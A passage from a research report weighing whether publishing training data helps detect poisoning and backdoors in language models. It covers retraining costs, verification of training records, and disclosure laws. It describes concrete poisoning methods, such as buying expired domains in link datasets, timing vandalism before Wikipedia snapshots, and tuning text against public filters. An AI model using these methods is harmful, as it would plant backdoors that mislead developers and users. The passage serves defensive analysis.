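of its training. With 250 documents, the first comes after 0.4%, so a checkpoint that has seen no poison saves almost nothing. In the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, however, 100 documents were too few to create a backdoor. The 100th comes after 40% of training, so an outsider who trusted that threshold could resume from there and save 40% of the compute. It would be a gamble, because the threshold may differ for other behaviours and later training may not erase what the model has already learned.

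Pretraining the smallest Olmicro model takes about a day on eight GPUs, according to Ai2. The largest takes about a week on 128 GPUs, or about 21,500 GPU-hours. A university might manage the largest run once, but few outsiders could repeat it to test several suspicions. The later stages of training a larger model can also take a lot of compute. For Olmo 3.1, Ai2 extended one reinforcement learning run by 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours.

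### The detection value of open data

The value of open data for detection can be defined as

V = P(detection with data and weights) − P(detection with weights alone).

Both probabilities have to be measured at the same false positive rate, since a detector that flags every model catches every backdoor. In theory, V should never be negative, because a competent defender can ignore data that doesn't help. In practice, more material can confuse an auditor, as queries at first did in the fine-tuning audits by Egler and colleagues.

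Any attack falls into one of four cases, depending on which kind of defense finds it.

| What finds the attack | Example | Detection value of open data | Value after detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-side defenses only | A few harmful examples, hidden behind a trigger that nobody thinks to test | Full | Tracing and repair |
| Model-side defenses only | A backdoor that an attacker has edited into the weights | None | A clean model can be rebuilt |
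| Both | A malicious link that always follows the same trigger | Little | Tracing and repair |
| Neither alone | The triggered version of Phantom Transfer | None, unless the two kinds of evidence work together | Answers can be regenerated once someone suspects the data |

If a is the share of attacks that only data-side defenses find, d is the share that neither kind finds alone, and q is the chance of finding one of the latter by combining the two, then

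V = a + qd.

As a hypothetical example, if 20% of attacks are in the first row and 30% are in the last, and combining methods finds one in ten of the attacks in the last row, then V is 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.30, or 0.23. Attacks that model-side defenses already find add nothing to V, even if data-side defenses also work well on them.

Combining a model scan with a search of the training data can succeed when the scan gives a clue that is too weak to count as a detection. Microsoft's scanner found pieces of the attacker's sentence and then discarded them. Anyone who searched the tuning data for those pieces would have seen the trigger beside them.

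The third row understates the value of the data because real methods succeed only some of the time. If a model-side scan and a data filter each have a 60% chance of finding an attack, and they fail independently, together they have an 84% chance. Running both also produces more false positives, so each may need a stricter threshold.

The audits by Egler and colleagues come closest to measuring V, with a gain of up to 53 percentage points at a false positive rate of 5%. But the baseline auditor could only query the models, so the gain may be smaller for someone who also has the weights.

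Publishing the corpus could further increase the chance of detecting an attack because it lets more people inspect the data, but only if some of them do. If 20 groups each have an independent 5% chance of noticing an attack, the chance that at least one does is 64%. If they all run the same public filter, the chance stays close to 5%.

### Deterrence

An attacker may be less willing to poison data that investigators can trace. This deterrent should work best against contractors and registered contributors, who could lose their reputation or income. Someone who posts anonymous comments on the web risks much less, although even they might not want investigators to connect hundreds of comments to one shop.

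Publication also gives defenders more time. An attacker may know that a poisoned example passes every current filter, but cannot withdraw it once others have copies of the dataset. A filter invented three years later can still be run on those copies. Later detection threatens the attacker only if the records of who supplied each example survive as long as the data does.

### Whether the published data is the real data

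A developer could publish a clean dataset and train on a different one. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes ways to check for this. The developer gives a verifier the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, and the verifier tests whether the checkpoints are consistent with the data and code.

One test relies on a short-lived kind of memorisation. For a training example d and a checkpoint with weights W, the verifier computes

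M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d.

This number usually jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d, then slowly declines. If the developer invented a checkpoint or skipped some of the claimed data, the jump is missing or too small. The test works on a small sample of the data. Running it on a 1% sample, along with the team's other new checks, takes about 1.3% as much compute as the original training run.

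The verifier can also rerun the training between two checkpoints and compare the result with the published weights. The two never match exactly, because hardware introduces small random differences, but undisclosed data makes the differences larger. Rerunning training takes more compute, so the verifier does it for only a few segments of the run.

Choi and colleagues derive the initial weights and the order of the examples from a cryptographic hash of the whole dataset, to prevent the developer from inventing a suitable dataset after training. Changing a single character would produce a different order, which would not match the checkpoints.

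In tests on GPT-2, a small language model, these checks exposed several kinds of false record, including one that joined two separate training runs. They also detected large amounts of undisclosed data. But the team says the method cannot detect small additions and so cannot yet reveal an inserted backdoor. In one test, the undisclosed data amounted to 5% of a segment, or about 25 million tokens. A set of 250 poisoned documents of 1,000 tokens each would contain 250,000 tokens, which is about a hundredth of that amount and half of one batch in a run of 18,000 batches.

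So a dishonest developer can still hide enough poison for a backdoor. Open data is much more useful against a stranger or a contractor who poisons an honest developer's data, because that developer has no reason to publish a false version. The published data may still differ from what the model was trained on if the developer filtered the training data again after making the public copy, but the checks would expose a large mismatch.

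### Backdoors edited into the weights

An attacker who edits a model's weights directly, as in Microsoft's Lazarus technique, leaves no trace in the training data. Searching the corpus would miss the attack, and a clean result could give false reassurance.

Open data can still help with such an attack indirectly. An outsider with the data and code can train a replacement without the edit, or use that replacement as a reference model if no trusted one exists. Because training runs differ randomly, the outsider would have to compare how the two models behave instead of comparing their weights number by number. Retraining takes as much compute as the original run, unless a trusted checkpoint exists from shortly before the edit. Choi and colleagues note that their checks cannot detect small edits to the weights.

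If someone uploads an altered copy of a well-known model, anyone can compare its files with the developer's originals. This requires open weights but not the training data.

### What an open corpus teaches attackers

Publishing a dataset's sources also tells attackers where to plant poison. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to exploit this.

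The first attack works against datasets that consist of links. LAION-400M, for example, lists the web addresses of some 400 million images with their captions, and each user downloads the images separately. An attacker can buy domains on the list that have expired and serve different images to everyone who downloads the dataset later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, for $60 a year.

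An attack may need far fewer images. In a simulation with a $1,000 budget for domains, the team replaced 1,000 images and left their captions unchanged. A model trained on the result misclassified a chosen image as the attacker wanted in 60% of cases. The team also bought a few expired domains to see who was still downloading the datasets, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They searched two datasets for signs of a real attack of this kind and found none.

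The second attack relies on timing. Wikipedia forbids crawling the live site and publishes regular snapshots instead, so an attacker only has to vandalise an article just before the snapshot reaches it. The snapshot process goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so an attacker can use the timing of earlier snapshots to predict when it will reach a given article. Most predictions were accurate to within about half an hour. Editors usually revert vandalism quickly, but about a third of reversions take more than an hour, and reverting the live page doesn't remove poisoned text that the snapshot has already copied. The team estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way if nobody blocked the account.

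Both attacks have partial remedies. The maintainer of a list of links can publish a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each original file, and users can discard any file that no longer matches. This stops the attack completely but discards a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those had the same hash. Most of the other online images had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing. Wikipedia could defend against the timing attack by taking snapshots of articles in random order, or by holding each snapshot for a day so that editors can correct it.

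The first attack depends on the developer releasing links without the content, which is a reason to publish more. When a developer publishes the text itself, as Ai2 does, every user gets the same copy and can check its hash without losing any data. Carlini and colleagues also conclude that web datasets need more transparency, and suggest public records of what each link contained so that nobody can quietly give different users different data.

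Secrecy about the corpus does less to prevent the timing attack, since the attacker needs to know only that developers train on Wikipedia, which is already widely known. Keeping less obvious sources secret would offer a little protection.

Publishing the filters is a more serious drawback. Graf and colleagues used a public corpus's own filters to estimate how many planted comments would survive, and an attacker could use the same filters to choose the wording that survives best. A developer can limit this risk by publishing the data but keeping one poison filter secret. Outsiders could still run their own filters but could not check how well the secret one works.

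### Private access for auditors

A developer that will not publish its data could let selected auditors examine it. Choi and colleagues assume this arrangement and suggest that auditors could work on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. Auditors could run every data-side method from the preceding sections there, and the three successful teams in the auditing contest had much the same access. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that publishing a searchable corpus makes personal details and copyrighted text easier to find, and limiting access to auditors would avoid this problem.

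Private access would lack some of the benefits of publication. Fewer people would inspect the data, and probably only for a limited time. In the kettle example, an auditor who found the 262 examples might not be free to warn other developers. The contract could allow auditors to publish hashes of the poisoned examples, but these would match only exact copies.

A developer could also keep the data private and let outsiders search it. OLMoTrace works for any model whose provider has the full training data, and the provider could return only the number of matches for a phrase. Those counts would have been enough for the outsider to see that "copper kettle" and the shop's name kept appearing together. But the outsider would have to trust the developer to search all the data, and could not run a filter over it or retrain the model.

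Cryptography might replace some of that trust. *ZKPROV* (2025) describes a zero-knowledge proof that a model was trained on a particular approved dataset, meaning a proof that reveals nothing beyond that fact. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) offers similar proofs for fine-tuning and stresses that they mean little without credible information about the data. A model trained on a poisoned dataset would pass if the approver had missed the poison, so someone still has to inspect the examples.

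### What disclosure laws require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Providers must name the large public datasets they used and describe their other sources in general terms. For scraped web content, they must list the top 10% of domains by volume, or fewer if the provider is a small company.

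California's AB 2013, now section 3111 of the California Civil Code, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data covering twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (which can be a range), when the data was collected, and whether the developer cleaned it or used synthetic data. Some security, aviation and defense systems are exempt. The law does not require developers to publish the data itself.

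Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging California's AI training-transparency law as compelled speech and says that even a partial account of its sources could help competitors. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026 and criticised xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief in favour of transparency (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that the appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later. Developers have to comply in the meantime.

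No data-side defense can run on such a summary, since even counting a phrase requires the text. But if someone finds poison in a public dataset, EU summaries could help with warnings, because they may show which other models used it if the dataset was large enough that developers had to name it. The California summaries can be too vague even for that. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's summary groups the data for all the company's systems into broad categories such as public material, data from partners and synthetic data.
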